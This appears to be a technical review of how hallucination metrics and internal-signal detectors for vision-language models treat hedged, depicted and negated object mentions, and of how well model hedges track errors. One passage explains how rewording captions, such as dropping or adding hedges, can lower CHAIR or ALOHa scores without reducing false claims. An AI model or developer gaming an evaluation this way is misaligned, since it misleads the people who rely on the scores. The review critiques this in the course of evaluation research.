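HAT, a dataset built to test the metric, contains 490 machine-written captions for COCO images, 400 of which are for testing. Experts marked the words in the captions that the image doesn't support.

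| | Localization accuracy | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| CHAIR | 6.7% | 36.9% |
| ALOHa | 20.3% | 48.6% |

Localization accuracy is the share of faulty captions in which the metric correctly identifies a wrong word. Average precision measures how well the metric separates faulty captions from the rest, and always making the same guess would score 33.8%. Both caption metrics score low partly because HAT includes wrong verbs, numbers and relations, which a metric for objects cannot find.

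ALOHa doesn't always outperform CHAIR. On FOIL, a set of COCO captions with one object swapped for a similar one, such as a bus for a car, CHAIR located the error 79% of the time and ALOHa 40%. FOIL is nearly ideal for word matching because the swapped words come from CHAIR's own list of categories. On a similar set with a wider range of objects, ALOHa's accuracy was 45% and CHAIR's was 14%.

HAT can't show whether ALOHa should delete hedged objects. HAT's annotators were told to mark a word if it was impossible to tell whether the image supported it, and their instructions don't mention hedges. An annotator following them might well mark "dog" in "possibly a dog", and ALOHa would then lose points for deleting the dog. Petryk and colleagues tried the metric with other language models, embeddings and sources of reference objects, but they report no version that keeps the hedged objects. A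 manual check found that about 3% of the objects on ChatGPT's lists weren't in the text, but it didn't cover how often ChatGPT marks hedges correctly.

ALOHa deletes hedged objects, so it doesn't penalize hedging. If a caption puts "possibly" before every object, the candidate set is empty and the formula has no scores to take a minimum of. Even one hedge can raise a caption's score considerably, because that score is the lowest of its object scores. If the model had written "there may be a handbag beside him", ALOHa would have deleted the handbag, the one object that lowered the caption's score.

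A smaller leniency comes from hedges in the human-written reference captions. If a person wrote "possibly a Frisbee" about an image, the Frisbee stays on the reference list, so a model that asserts a Frisbee without hedging gets full credit.

### How often CHAIR and THRONE count a hedge

Hsu and colleagues ran CHAIR and THRONE on NAME-Bench, where every mention has a label for what the text asserts. They did not test ALOHa. A metric that counts only hallucinated claims would score 0% on every row of this table except the last, where it would score 100%. The table's ranges cover the five captioning models.

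| Kind of mention | CHAIR counts | THRONE counts |
|---|---|---|
| Hedge | 49–59% | 55–62% |
| Depiction | 36–52% | 58–66% |
| Purpose | 34–38% | 29–62% |
| Negation | 30–68% | 0–14% |
| All non-assertive mentions | 46–54% | 48–55% |
| Hallucinated claims | 64–92% | 97–100% |

So both metrics count about half of the non-assertive mentions as hallucinations. CHAIR can't detect hedges, and it leaves out the other half only because those objects are on its list of things that are present. Its figure for hedges therefore mostly reflects how often the hedged object was missing. THRONE also never counts an object as a hallucination if COCO's annotators marked it as present, whatever the wording.

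THRONE handles negation well because a denial clearly answers the question its judges are asked. If the caption says "no cars are visible", the answer to "Is there a car in this image?" is "no". "There may be a dog" gives no clear answer, but the judge still has to choose "yes" or "no". Two of the three versions of the question make "yes" more likely because they ask whether the text implies or explicitly mentions a dog, and a hedge arguably does both. Depictions cause a similar problem, since many people would say there is a horse in an image that shows a poster of one.

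Hsu and colleagues used a majority vote for the THRONE figures in the table so that every mention would get a verdict. THRONE's default rule requires all nine votes to agree, which leaves most of the difficult mentions unscored. For the four newer models combined, the default rule drops 68% of hedges but only 6% of claims about objects that are present. THRONE still counts 55% of the remaining hedges as hallucinations, compared with 57% of hedges under the majority vote. The default rule also drops 22% of the newer models' real hallucinations.

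Kaul and colleagues report that, for most models, the nine votes split on between 2% and 4% of the 400,000 questions, which leads to dropped answers. Most of the questions are trivial, such as those about giraffes or snowboards when the description is of a kitchen. With 80 questions per description, even 2.4% comes to about two dropped objects per description, which is a lot if they tend to be the objects the text is least clear about.

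Perhaps the judges were just too weak, as Flan-T5 models are small and fairly old. Hsu and colleagues therefore replaced them with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a larger open model, and kept the same three questions. On the four newer models, a majority of its votes counted fewer non-assertive mentions as hallucinations:

| Kind of mention | Flan-T5 | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Hedge | 57% | 50% |
| Depiction | 60% | 47% |
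| Purpose | 38% | 24% |
| Negation | 3% | 2% |
| All non-assertive mentions | 51% | 41% |

The better judge helped most with depictions and purposes and least with hedges, apart from negations, where there was little room to improve. But it found only 93% of real hallucinations, compared with 98% for Flan-T5. Hsu and colleagues conclude that a metric will keep making this mistake as long as it checks whether the text names or implies an object, rather than whether the text asserts that the object is there. I think the hedge results suggest this, but the experiment changed only the judge, so it doesn't show how much rewording the question would help the same judge, or how a much stronger model would answer the original question.

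### What this does to a reported hallucination rate

How much the miscount distorts a score depends on how often a model writes non-assertive mentions and how often its claims are false. Hsu and colleagues measured both rates on 2,000 random images per model. The last column combines these rates with the shares that CHAIR counts.

| Model | Non-assertive share of mentions | Hallucinated share of claims | Non-assertive share of CHAIR's hallucinations |
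|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 1.3% | 28.2% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 5.0% | 6.6% | 37% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 4.8% | 8.9% | 28% |
| InternVL3-8B | 4.2% | 7.0% | 33% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-2-8B | 4.4% | 5.7% | 37% |

For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, about 37% of the hallucinations CHAIR reports are not existence claims. Out of 1,000 object mentions, 50 are non-assertive and 950 are existence claims. CHAIR counts 49% of the non-assertive mentions as hallucinations, or 24.5. Of the existence claims, 6.6% (62.7) are hallucinated, and CHAIR counts 68% of those, or 42.6. The total it reports is therefore about 67.

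The same steps for LLaVA-1.5, whose false claims are far more frequent, give 6 non-assertive mentions among 262 counted hallucinations.

These percentages are estimates. The shares that CHAIR counts come from NAME-Bench's evaluation sets, which contain extra non-assertive mentions, so the mix in ordinary captions may differ.

For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, CHAIR counts 67 hallucinations per 1,000 mentions, or 6.7%, which is close to the hallucinated share of claims, 6.6%. The figures are close because CHAIR includes 24.5 errors that aren't claims and leaves out 20 hallucinated claims. It leaves those out mainly because a human caption names the object. In some of these cases, the object may really be there and COCO's annotators may have missed it. If so, the true rate is below 6.6% and CHAIR's total is too high.

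A plausible total can still mislead someone comparing two versions of a model. Suppose a developer trains Qwen2.5-VL-7B to leave out every hedged mention and changes nothing else. Hedges make up 51% of its non-assertive mentions in NAME-Bench, or about 26 per 1,000 mentions, and CHAIR counts 52% of them, or about 13, as hallucinations. Without them, CHAIR falls from 6.7% to 5.5%. The developer could report that hallucinations are down by nearly a fifth, although the model makes as many false claims as before.

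The problem is worse if the model keeps the objects and drops only the hedges, writing "there is a dog" where it used to write "there may be a dog". CHAIR stays at 6.7% because it counts an object the same way with or without a hedge. But at least 13 more claims are false, and the real rate of false claims rises from 6.6% to about 7.8%. If a model learned to hedge its false claims, its CHAIR score would not improve either, while ALOHa would stop penalizing those claims altogether.

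Hsu and colleagues don't claim that any published method has raised its score through such a change in wording, but there is earlier evidence that a caption score can rise along with hallucination. Rohrbach and colleagues found that training a captioning model called TopDown directly on CIDEr, a standard caption score, raised that score from 107.6 to 117.2 and the share of its captions with a hallucinated object from 8.4% to 13.6%.

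This distortion should have little effect on results for older models. If LLaVA-1.5 stopped writing non-assertive mentions, its CHAIR score would improve only from 26.2% to 25.9%. Kaul and colleagues trained the same model to list objects before describing an image, and its precision on THRONE, averaged over categories, rose from 69.9% to 87.2%. Non-assertive mentions are too rare in its captions to explain a gain of that size. For a newer model, an improvement of one or two points in CHAIR could come entirely from a change in wording, and the only way to find out is to count the hedges and denials before and after.

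## Do detectors that read a model's internal signals separate hedges from claims?

CHAIR and THRONE can only score captions of images whose objects people have already listed. Detectors don't need such a list. They estimate how likely each object mention is to be hallucinated, and many do this using numbers the vision-language model already produces as it writes. Chen and colleagues point out that this requires no second model or extra run, which suits real-time use. But the detectors that find hallucinations best also flag more than half of the hedges in newer models' captions.

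### What the detectors read

Most of these detectors use one of three signals.

- **Attention.** To predict the next token, the model gives a weight to every earlier token, including the tokens that represent the image. It does this separately in each of many "heads", which are spread over dozens of layers. If the image got little weight when the model wrote "dog", the word may have come from habit.
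- **Hidden states.** These are the vectors that represent each token inside the model, one per layer. Nobody can read a hallucination off them directly, so a detector has to learn which patterns go with one.
- **Token probabilities.** A low probability for "dog", or a next-token distribution spread over many words, suggests that the model was unsure. It may only have been unsure whether to write "couch" or "sofa", though.

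A training-free score applies a fixed formula to one of the model's internal signals. A trained probe is a small classifier fitted to mentions labelled as hallucinated or not, so it also learns any flaws in the labels.

SVAR (Summed Visual Attention Ratio) is a training-free score from Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Devils in Middle Layers of Large Vision-Language Models*. It adds up the attention that the object word gives to the image in the model's middle layers:

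$$\text{SVAR} = a_5 + a_6 + \dots + a_{18}$$

where $a_\ell$ is the share of attention that goes to image tokens in layer $\ell$, averaged over the layer's heads. With 14 layers, the sum lies between 0 and 14, and a low value points to a hallucination. On 6,239 object words from LLaVA-1.5-7B, SVAR had an AUC of about 0.74. AUC is the chance that a detector ranks a random hallucinated mention as more suspicious than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5. When Jiang and colleagues instead trained a small neural network on the separate values from every head in those layers, the AUC was 0.90.

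Lookback Lens is a trained probe. Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, designed it for text-only models that summarize an article or answer questions about a passage. For each head it computes

$$\text{LR} = \frac{A(\text{context})}{A(\text{context}) + A(\text{new})}$$

where $A(\text{context})$ is the average attention per token of the supplied material and $A(\text{new})$ the average per token that the model has written so far. A ratio near 1 means that the head is looking back at the source, and a ratio near 0 that it is looking at the model's own text. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads gives 1,024 ratios, which a logistic regression combines into one probability. Hsu and colleagues adapted the method to captions by treating the image and the prompt as the context and averaging the ratios over the four tokens that end at the object word.

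Neither formula has a term for whether the sentence uses "there is" or "there may be". Lookback Lens could learn the difference, but only if its training data includes hedges labelled as harmless.

### Flag rates on NAME-Bench

Hsu and colleagues tested twelve detectors (five trained probes and seven training-free methods) on the labelled mentions in NAME-Bench. They first trained the probes on supported and hallucinated claims only.

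A detector produces a score, so it needs a threshold for flagging mentions, and a strict threshold would make any detector look good on hedges. For a fair comparison, the study set each detector's threshold on a separate calibration set so that it flagged 10% of the supported claims. The study then counted how many non-assertive mentions and how many hallucinated claims each detector flagged among mentions from other images.

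If a detector treated non-assertive mentions like supported claims, it would flag about 10% of them. The trained probes flagged 56% on average and the training-free scores 31%. Individual results ranged from 14% to 80%. (The range leaves out HALP, a further method that scores an image before the caption exists and so gives every mention in a caption the same score.)

The results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B are fairly typical of the newer models.

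| Detector | Hedge | Depiction | Purpose | Negation | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookback Lens (trained) | 71% | 75% | 39% | 29% | 67% |
| Hidden states, middle layer (trained) | 63% | 66% | 38% | 28% | 60% |
| SVAR (training-free) | 67% | 18% | 74% | 99% | 53% |
| Entropy of the next token (training-free) | 33% | 33% | 12% | 4% | 30% |

The trained probes do worst on hedges, such as "there may be a dog", and on depictions. On the four newer models, they flag 56% to 88% of hedges and 41% to 77% of depictions. On all five models, Lookback Lens flags a larger share of hedges (64% to 88%) than of hallucinated claims (54% to 71%).

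SVAR has nearly the opposite problem. It flags between 97% and 100% of negations, depending on the model, but at most 22% of depictions. This makes sense because SVAR measures attention to the image. When a model writes "horse" about a poster of a horse, it can attend to the pictured horse, but when it correctly writes "no cars are visible", the image contains no car to attend to.

A detector can flag few hedges and still be poor at detecting hallucinations. A random score, for example, would flag only about 10% of hedges at this threshold, because it would flag about 10% of everything. *GLSim* (2025) describes a method that compares the model's representation of the object word with its representation of the image. It flags only 21% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's non-assertive mentions, but its AUC for telling hallucinated claims from supported ones on that model is 0.52. Entropy has a higher AUC, 0.66,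 but that is still far below the middle-layer probe's 0.90.

### How much of this is position?

Hallucinations and hedges both tend to come late in a caption. In NAME-Bench, the median non-assertive mention comes about halfway through the caption, while the median supported claim comes about a fifth of the way through. A detector that responded only to how much text comes before a word could therefore seem to detect hallucinations, and could also flag hedges.

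Chen and colleagues checked this with a detector that uses only the object word's position. Its AUC averaged 0.80 over six models, compared with 0.81 for SVAR and PAS, the best of the seven methods they compared it with. PAS (Hoang-Xuan, Vu and colleagues, 2025) measures how much attention goes from the object word to the text the model has already written.

One experiment tested whether SVAR and PAS depend on an object word's position or merely correlate with it by deleting the sentences before the word and recomputing its score. A second version replaced those sentences with generic text unrelated to the image, which removes the content but keeps the word's position. For LLaVA-1.5-13B, position accounted for 93% of the fall in SVAR's hallucination score and 98% of the fall in PAS's. Both methods also performed almost as well when a blank grey image replaced the photograph, but dropped close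 to chance when the prompt asked for the smallest objects first.

*HaloProbe* (Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) explains why image attention had seemed so good at distinguishing real objects from hallucinated ones. Attention to the image falls as a caption gets longer, for both kinds of object. Real objects appear earlier on average, so their mean attention is higher. But at the same position in the caption, hallucinated objects usually receive at least as much image attention as real ones. This is a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within each group reverses when the groups are combined.

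Suppose, with invented numbers, that a real object gets 10 units of attention in the first half of a caption and 4 in the second, while a hallucinated one gets 11 and 5. If 80% of real objects but only 20% of hallucinated ones are in the first half, the averages are

$$0.8 \times 10 + 0.2 \times 4 = 8.8 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.2 \times 11 + 0.8 \times 5 = 6.2$$

Real objects appear to get more attention overall, although they get less in each half. Repetition also skews the comparison, because the first mention of an object gets more image attention than later ones and captions repeat real objects more often. When Zohrabi and colleagues compared only first mentions at the same position, the difference largely disappeared.

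Their own detector, HaloProbe, keeps the two kinds of evidence apart. One classifier, $f$, uses attention and token probabilities and learns from data rebalanced so that position and repetition no longer predict the answer. Another, $g$, uses only position and repetition, with their natural frequencies. Each estimates the probability that the object is real, and the two combine as

$$p = \frac{f g}{f g + (1-f)(1-g)}$$

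If the internal signals are only mildly favourable ($f = 0.6$) but the word comes early in the caption ($g = 0.9$), $p$ is 0.93. Position is misleading for hallucinated objects near the start of a caption and real ones near the end. On these objects, HaloProbe was right 62.3% of the time, compared with 52.7% for a classifier trained in the ordinary way. The separation helps, though 62.3% is still not much better than guessing.

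HaloProbe's training labels come from CHAIR, which can't detect hedges, so HaloProbe doesn't solve the problem with them. *HALMES* (2026), another attention-based method, also uses CHAIR to find hallucinated nouns. When GPT-5 deletes every object that HaloProbe flags, Qwen3-VL's CHAIR score falls from 8.0% to 4.3%. Some of that improvement may come from deleting hedges and correct denials rather than false claims.

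Hsu and colleagues repeated their tests on mentions matched for position. PAS fell to between 0.51 and 0.53 on every model, which means it had measured almost nothing but position. SVAR fell from 0.77 to 0.51 on LLaVA-1.5 but only from 0.70 to 0.62 on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The trained probes kept most of their accuracy. The middle-layer probe fell from 0.87 to 0.76 on LLaVA-1.5 and from 0.90 to 0.87 on Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

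Position doesn't explain why the trained probes flag non-assertive mentions, either. Matching position changed their flag rates on those mentions by at most three percentage points. On the newer models, the probes still flagged 48% to 79% of those mentions, compared with 11% to 21% of supported claims at the same positions.

### Retraining and filtering

Hsu and colleagues tried to stop trained probes from flagging non-assertive mentions by adding increasing amounts of such mentions, labelled as harmless, to the training data. The table shows the results for Lookback Lens. The number before the slash is the share of non-assertive mentions it flags, and the number after is the share of hallucinated claims it catches.

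| Non-assertive training examples | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | LLaVA-OneVision-2-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% / 54% | 67% / 64% | 80% / 71% |
| As common as in the model's own captions | 17% / 54% | 32% / 58% | 38% / 68% |
| 10% of the number of hallucinated claims | 4% / 52% | 31% / 58% | 39% / 67% |
| As many as available | 1% / 49% | 7% / 51% | 7% / 61% |

On LLaVA-1.5, adding 20 non-assertive examples more than halves the error, and adding about 100 lowers it to between 4% and 6% for all five probes. The four newer models need five to ten times as much non-assertive data, relative to the number of hallucinations, to lower the error to between 5% and 10%. With that much data, Lookback Lens catches 13 percentage points fewer hallucinations on Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

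The extra data also has to include hedges. When the researchers used only the other three kinds, the probes flagged 44% to 58% of the newer models' hedges, compared with 18% to 24% with hedges included. Depictions showed the same pattern. Leaving out purposes or negations mattered much less, so probes don't seem to learn a general idea of not asserting something from phrases like "possibly" and "a picture of".

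The difficulty seems to come largely from how the newer models write. In a control experiment, all the models processed LLaVA-1.5's captions instead of their own. With those captions, adding non-assertive examples equal to 10% of the hallucinations lowered the probe results on the newer models to between 2% and 11%, close to LLaVA-1.5's own results.

Training-free scores can't be retrained, but a text filter can run before any detector. The filter is a classifier that uses hidden states from the language model alone, without the image. It stops the detector from flagging mentions that it classifies as non-assertive. It caught 62% to 69% of non-assertive mentions and reduced the training-free scores' flag rates from 14–57% to 2–19%. It also wrongly exempted some hallucinated claims, 0.2% of them on LLaVA-1.5 and 2% to 4% on the newer models. The filter is weakest on hedges and missed 42% to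 50% of them on the newer models.

A judge model that reads the caption could do the same job more accurately, but calling one for every mention while the caption is being generated takes a lot of compute. This matters much less when scoring finished captions.

### Hedges about absent and present objects

So far, every flag on a hedge has counted as a mistake. On the newer models, though, the middle-layer probe flags hedges far more often when the object is absent than when it is present. Hsu and colleagues ran the same comparison with a probe on the language model alone, which never receives the image.

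| Model | Middle layer: absent | Middle layer: present | Text only: absent | Text only: present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 64% | 62% | 55% | 60% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 74% | 45% | 61% | 47% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 73% | 43% | 65% | 45% |
| InternVL3-8B | 80% | 44% | 76% | 38% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-2-8B | 83% | 47% | 73% | 45% |

If a flag means "this is a hallucinated claim", all of these flags are errors. The probe also flags 43% to 47% of hedges about objects that are present, more than four times the rate for supported claims, and those flags are wrong however hedges are counted. Counting hedges as weak claims would make it correct to flag hedges about absent objects, but not to flag depictions, purposes and negations, and the retrained probes flag 29% to 58% of those from the newer models.

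The difference between absent and present objects is useful if a flag means "this object is probably not in the image", because a reader told that there may be a dog would like to know whether there is one. There is other evidence that models carry this information internally. *Unveiling the Response of Large Vision-Language Models to Visually Absent Tokens* (2025) identifies neurons that respond strongly to words for things missing from the image, even when the model wrongly answers that those things are there.

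In practice, the probe helps somewhat, but not enough to settle whether a hedged object is present. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the probe's overall flag rate on hedges (63%) implies that about 62 of every 100 hedged objects in the test were absent. The probe would flag about 46 of those 62 and 17 of the 38 that were present. A flag therefore raises the chance that the object is absent from 62% to 73%, and the lack of a flag lowers it to about 43%.

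Much of the signal also comes from the wording rather than the image. On the newer models, the text-only probe separates hedges about absent objects from hedges about present ones with an AUC of 0.61 to 0.75, and a probe on the full model's hidden states scores only 0.03 to 0.10 higher. Perhaps some kinds of object are usually missing when a model hedges about them, or the surrounding sentences indicate that a guess is wrong. On LLaVA-1.5, neither probe can distinguish the two kinds of hedge.

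It seems best to treat these scores as rough estimates of whether an object is present and to judge from the text whether the caption claims it is. The distinction matters most when software acts on the flags. A tool that deletes every mention of a flagged object might improve a caption by removing a hedge about a dog that isn't in the image, but if it used SVAR, it would also delete nearly every correct statement that something isn't there.

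## Do a model's hedges track what it gets wrong?

The hedge in "there may be a dog" is informative only if the dog is missing more often after those words than after "there is a dog". If a model hedges equally often whether its descriptions are right or wrong, its hedges don't help a reader find the errors. Testing this requires checking many statements, both hedged and unhedged, against the correct answers.

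The simplest test compares how often objects are absent from the image after a hedge and after a plain claim. The figures from Hsu and colleagues allow a rough comparison. CHAIR's counts suggest that at least 49% to 54% of the newer models' hedged objects were absent, compared with 5.7% to 8.9% of the objects they plainly claimed, which makes hedged objects six to nine times as likely to be absent. For LLaVA-1.5, the figures are 59% and 28.2%, so hedged objects were about twice as likely to be absent.

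The comparison is imperfect because the hedges come from an enriched sample and the claims from random images. Hedges and false claims both tend to come late in captions, but position alone is unlikely to explain a gap this large. The newer models' hedges seem to carry some information about what the models get wrong.

Hedges are also rare. Qwen2.5-VL-7B claims or suggests roughly 76 absent objects per 1,000 object mentions, and it hedges only about 13 of them, or one in six.

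### Comparing each phrase with its record

A finer test groups statements by hedge phrase and compares how often each group is right with the confidence that the phrase conveys.

1. Find the hedge that applies to each object. For radiology reports, *Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports* (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Flash extract only the words that express uncertainty about a given finding. This produced 42 phrases that occurred more than ten times.
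2. Give each phrase a probability, such as 70% for "probably".
3. Check whether the object is there. If it isn't, the guess counts as wrong.
4. Compare the share of right guesses with the probability.

Agreement between expressed confidence and how often a model is right is called calibration. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,\lvert \text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m \rvert$$

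where $n_m$ is the number of statements in group $m$, $n$ the total, $\text{acc}_m$ the share that are right and $\text{conf}_m$ the average confidence. Studies often sort statements into ten bands of confidence instead of grouping them by phrase.

Suppose that two models each make 100 statements about objects and that 75 are right in both cases (the numbers are invented).

| Wording | Statements | Confidence conveyed | Model A right | Model B right |
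|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 60 | 95% | 54 (90%) | 45 (75%) |
| "Probably" | 20 | 70% | 13 (65%) | 15 (75%) |
| "Possibly" | 20 | 40% | 8 (40%) | 15 (75%) |

$$\text{ECE}_A = 0.6 \times 0.05 + 0.2 \times 0.05 + 0.2 \times 0 = 0.04$$

$$\text{ECE}_B = 0.6 \times 0.20 + 0.2 \times 0.05 + 0.2 \times 0.35 = 0.20$$

Model B hedges out of habit. Its statements are right equally often whatever the wording.

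A low ECE doesn't prove that hedges are informative, though. If a third model put "probably" in front of all 100 statements and got 75 right, its ECE would be 0.05, almost as good as model A's, but its hedges wouldn't help anyone decide which statements to check. The difference shows up in AUC, which is 0.77 for model A and 0.5 for the other two when statements are ranked by how confident their wording is and ties count half.

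### What probability does "likely" convey?

The result depends on the probabilities assigned in step 2. If readers take "probably" to mean 80% and "possibly" to mean 20%, model A's ECE rises from 0.04 to 0.10, although the model wrote the same words. Its AUC doesn't change, because the phrases keep their order.

One way to get these probabilities is to ask people. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, had four language models write answers at five levels of confidence and sampled 10,000 of them. Five crowdworkers scored each answer from 0 to 100. The researchers discarded every score more than one standard deviation from the average that reliable workers gave for that level, which left 12,762 of the 50,000 scores. They kept the 1,622 answers that still had at least three scores.

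That filter removes careless answers, but it must also remove much honest disagreement. The researchers say that either 30% or 70% could be a reasonable reading of "I believe the answer is apple".

Judge models are another option. On the filtered answers, GPT-5's scores had a mean squared error of 183, or a typical miss of 13 or 14 points out of 100. A small model trained on human scores had an error of 51, or about 7 points, and cost almost nothing to run. The comparison somewhat favours the small model because its training scores had passed through the same filter as the test scores.

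A judge's uncertainty scores can also reflect something other than hedging. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) found that its judge tended to give high uncertainty scores to answers that ignored the instructions. Many of those answers were wrong, so small models seemed better at signalling their errors than they were.

Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, replace the single number with a Beta distribution, a curve over the probabilities that different readers might take from a statement. It has two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$:

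$$\text{mean} = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta} \qquad\qquad \text{concentration} = \alpha+\beta$$

The mean is the average reading, and the concentration is higher when readers agree more. Beta(14, 6) and Beta(1.4, 0.6) both have a mean of 0.7. With Beta(14, 6), most readings fall between 60% and 80%, while with Beta(1.4, 0.6) they spread over nearly the whole range.

Yeh and colleagues fit the curve to the whole statement, because a word like "likely" reads differently beside other cues and in different contexts. This seems more realistic than giving each word a fixed value. However, language models produced the ratings behind their list of hedges, so the spread shows how much the models' ratings differ, which may not match how much people's ratings would.

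Conventions also differ between languages. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025), three people per language sorted GPT-4o's confidence phrases into weak, moderate and strong. Their agreement (kappa) ranged from 0.26 in Mandarin to 0.45 in English. They mostly agreed about weak phrases but disagreed about where "moderate" ends and "strong" begins.

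### Numerical confidence about images

Asking a vision-language model to give its confidence as a percentage avoids having to interpret its words. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues did this with questions about images and videos in *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (2025). The table gives some of their results on MMMU-Pro, a set of hard questions from many academic subjects, and IsoBench, which presents the same problem as an image or as text, such as a function shown as a graph or as an equation.

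| Model | MMMU-Pro accuracy | MMMU-Pro ECE | IsoBench ECE, image | IsoBench ECE, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 73.7% | 0.047 | 0.037 | 0.081 |
| o4-mini | 68.7% | 0.174 | 0.110 | 0.058 |
| o1 | 70.4% | 0.245 | 0.265 | 0.109 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.0% | 0.321 | 0.216 | 0.131 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 53.8% | 0.392 | 0.431 | 0.200 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 38.7% | 0.496 | 0.467 | 0.284 |

Most of the error is overconfidence. If Qwen2.5-VL-7B was overconfident at every confidence level, its average stated confidence on MMMU-Pro must have been about 88%, although it got 39% of the questions right. Nearly all the models were also worse calibrated when they had to read the problem from an image. They solved fewer problems that way, and their confidence evidently did not fall enough to match.

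Xuan and colleagues credit the good calibration of o3 and o4-mini to their ability to use images while reasoning. Accuracy alone doesn't explain it. On MathVista, a set of visual mathematics problems, every model scored between 43% and 50%, but o3's ECE was 0.242 and the others' ranged from 0.388 to 0.485. Still, only these two models had this ability, and both are from OpenAI and differ from the rest in many other ways.

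These results come from exam-style questions, with prompts that asked the model to give its confidence as a number. They are a reason to distrust a caption model that reports 90% confidence, but they don't show whether it writes "possibly" where it is more likely to be wrong.

### Hedged wording in text-only answers

The most detailed evidence on hedged wording comes from models that answer questions without images. Tao, Yeh and colleagues gave models short factual questions from SimpleQA and used their small model to turn the wording of each answer into a probability. They tried an ordinary prompt and one that told the models to hedge when uncertain.

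| Model | ECE, ordinary prompt | ECE, told to hedge | AUC, ordinary prompt | AUC, told to hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.57 |

With the ordinary prompt, the wording of an answer barely indicated whether it was right for most of these models. The instruction helped a lot in some cases, which suggests that those models had usable information about their own errors but did not express it by default. But some of the gain in AUC may come from refusals, because the researchers counted "I don't know" as zero confidence when calculating AUC and excluded it from the ECE.

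It isn't clear whether hedges or percentages are the better signal. On the same questions, GPT-5's numerical confidence had an AUC of 0.72, well above that of its hedges, but Claude Sonnet 4's had an AUC of only 0.49, well below that of its hedges. Tao, Dong and colleagues tested 80 text models on multiple-choice questions and found that hedges were better calibrated than percentages and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. They asked for both forms in one prompt and used a judge model to interpret the hedges, so the two studies aren't directly comparable.

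The best evidence that hedging is partly style comes from Rathi and colleagues. They gave GPT-4o the same multiple-choice questions in five languages and asked it to include a phrase expressing its confidence. In Japanese, 59% of the phrases were weak, compared with about 4% in English, but accuracy was almost the same (77% in Japanese and 81% in English). In Mandarin, 80% of the phrases were strong and accuracy was 76%. These differences match how people hedge in those languages. The prompts contained sample phrases from speakers of each language, which may have exaggerated the differences.

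Within a language, GPT-4o's answers were slightly more likely to be right when strongly worded. In English, 89% of its strongly worded answers were right, compared with 81% of all its answers. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 62% and 59%, and accuracy did not differ significantly between weak, moderate and strong phrases for either Llama model.

A model can also choose the wrong words even when it has the right probability. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) tested nine language models by giving them samples from a known probability distribution and asking them to pick a description from a list running from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". The models usually repeated their choice when given the same input again, but they often used a stronger phrase for a lower probability than for a higher one. Giving them the exact figures instead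 of samples did not solve the problem. Better estimates of its own errors may therefore not be enough to make a model hedge well.

### Teaching a model to mark its guesses

An early attempt with images used brackets instead of hedges. In *HallE-Control*, Zhai, Yang and colleagues (2023) tested whether a recognition program called RAM could find the objects that COCO's annotators had marked in each image. In LLaVA's training captions, they bracketed the objects RAM missed, then trained LLaVA on the result. COCO lists all of these objects as present, so the brackets taught the model to mark objects that are hard to see rather than objects that are absent.

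They then tested the model on 100 images from another collection, with GPT-4 checking the objects in each caption against a list.

| Model | Bracketed objects absent | Other objects absent |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-7B | 63.9% | 17.1% |
| LLaVA-13B | 62.3% | 11.6% |

The brackets clearly tracked errors, but many errors fell outside them. The 7B model's captions averaged 1.66 bracketed objects and 7.63 others. That works out to about 1.06 absent objects per caption inside brackets and 1.30 outside, so about 45% of the absent objects were bracketed.

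The paper reports that the share of hallucinated objects fell from 25.3% to 14.0% for this model. But if you count every absent object, bracketed or not, the share is still about 25%, so the model had learned to mark its guesses, which is useful, but not to make fewer of them. Zhai and colleagues changed the CHAIR formula for this comparison, and their figures fit a rule that removes bracketed objects from the errors but keeps them in the total. With the 13B model's averages, that rule gives exactly the published figure, 9.86%.

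HallE-Control adds a single trained layer with a setting from −1 to +1 that controls how freely the model mentions inferred objects. The 13B model's hallucination rate was 6.4% at −1 and 14.6% at +1. The 13B result also depends on how the formula treats brackets, because this version kept them. The 7B version had no brackets, and its rate fell only from 26.6% to 20.9%.

Later work changes how text models hedge, through training or editing. Tao, Yeh and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question from Qwen3-8B, measured how much the answers differed in meaning, and trained the model to word its answers with matching confidence. On NQ-Open, which the model had not trained on, ECE fell from 0.44 to 0.28 with an ordinary prompt and AUC rose from 0.50 to 0.73. On the harder SimpleQA, ECE fell only from 0.78 to 0.76.

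Yeh and colleagues leave the model alone and rewrite its answers. They first correct the mean confidence $\mu$ of each statement:

$$\mu' = \sigma\big(w \cdot \text{logit}(\mu) + b\big)$$

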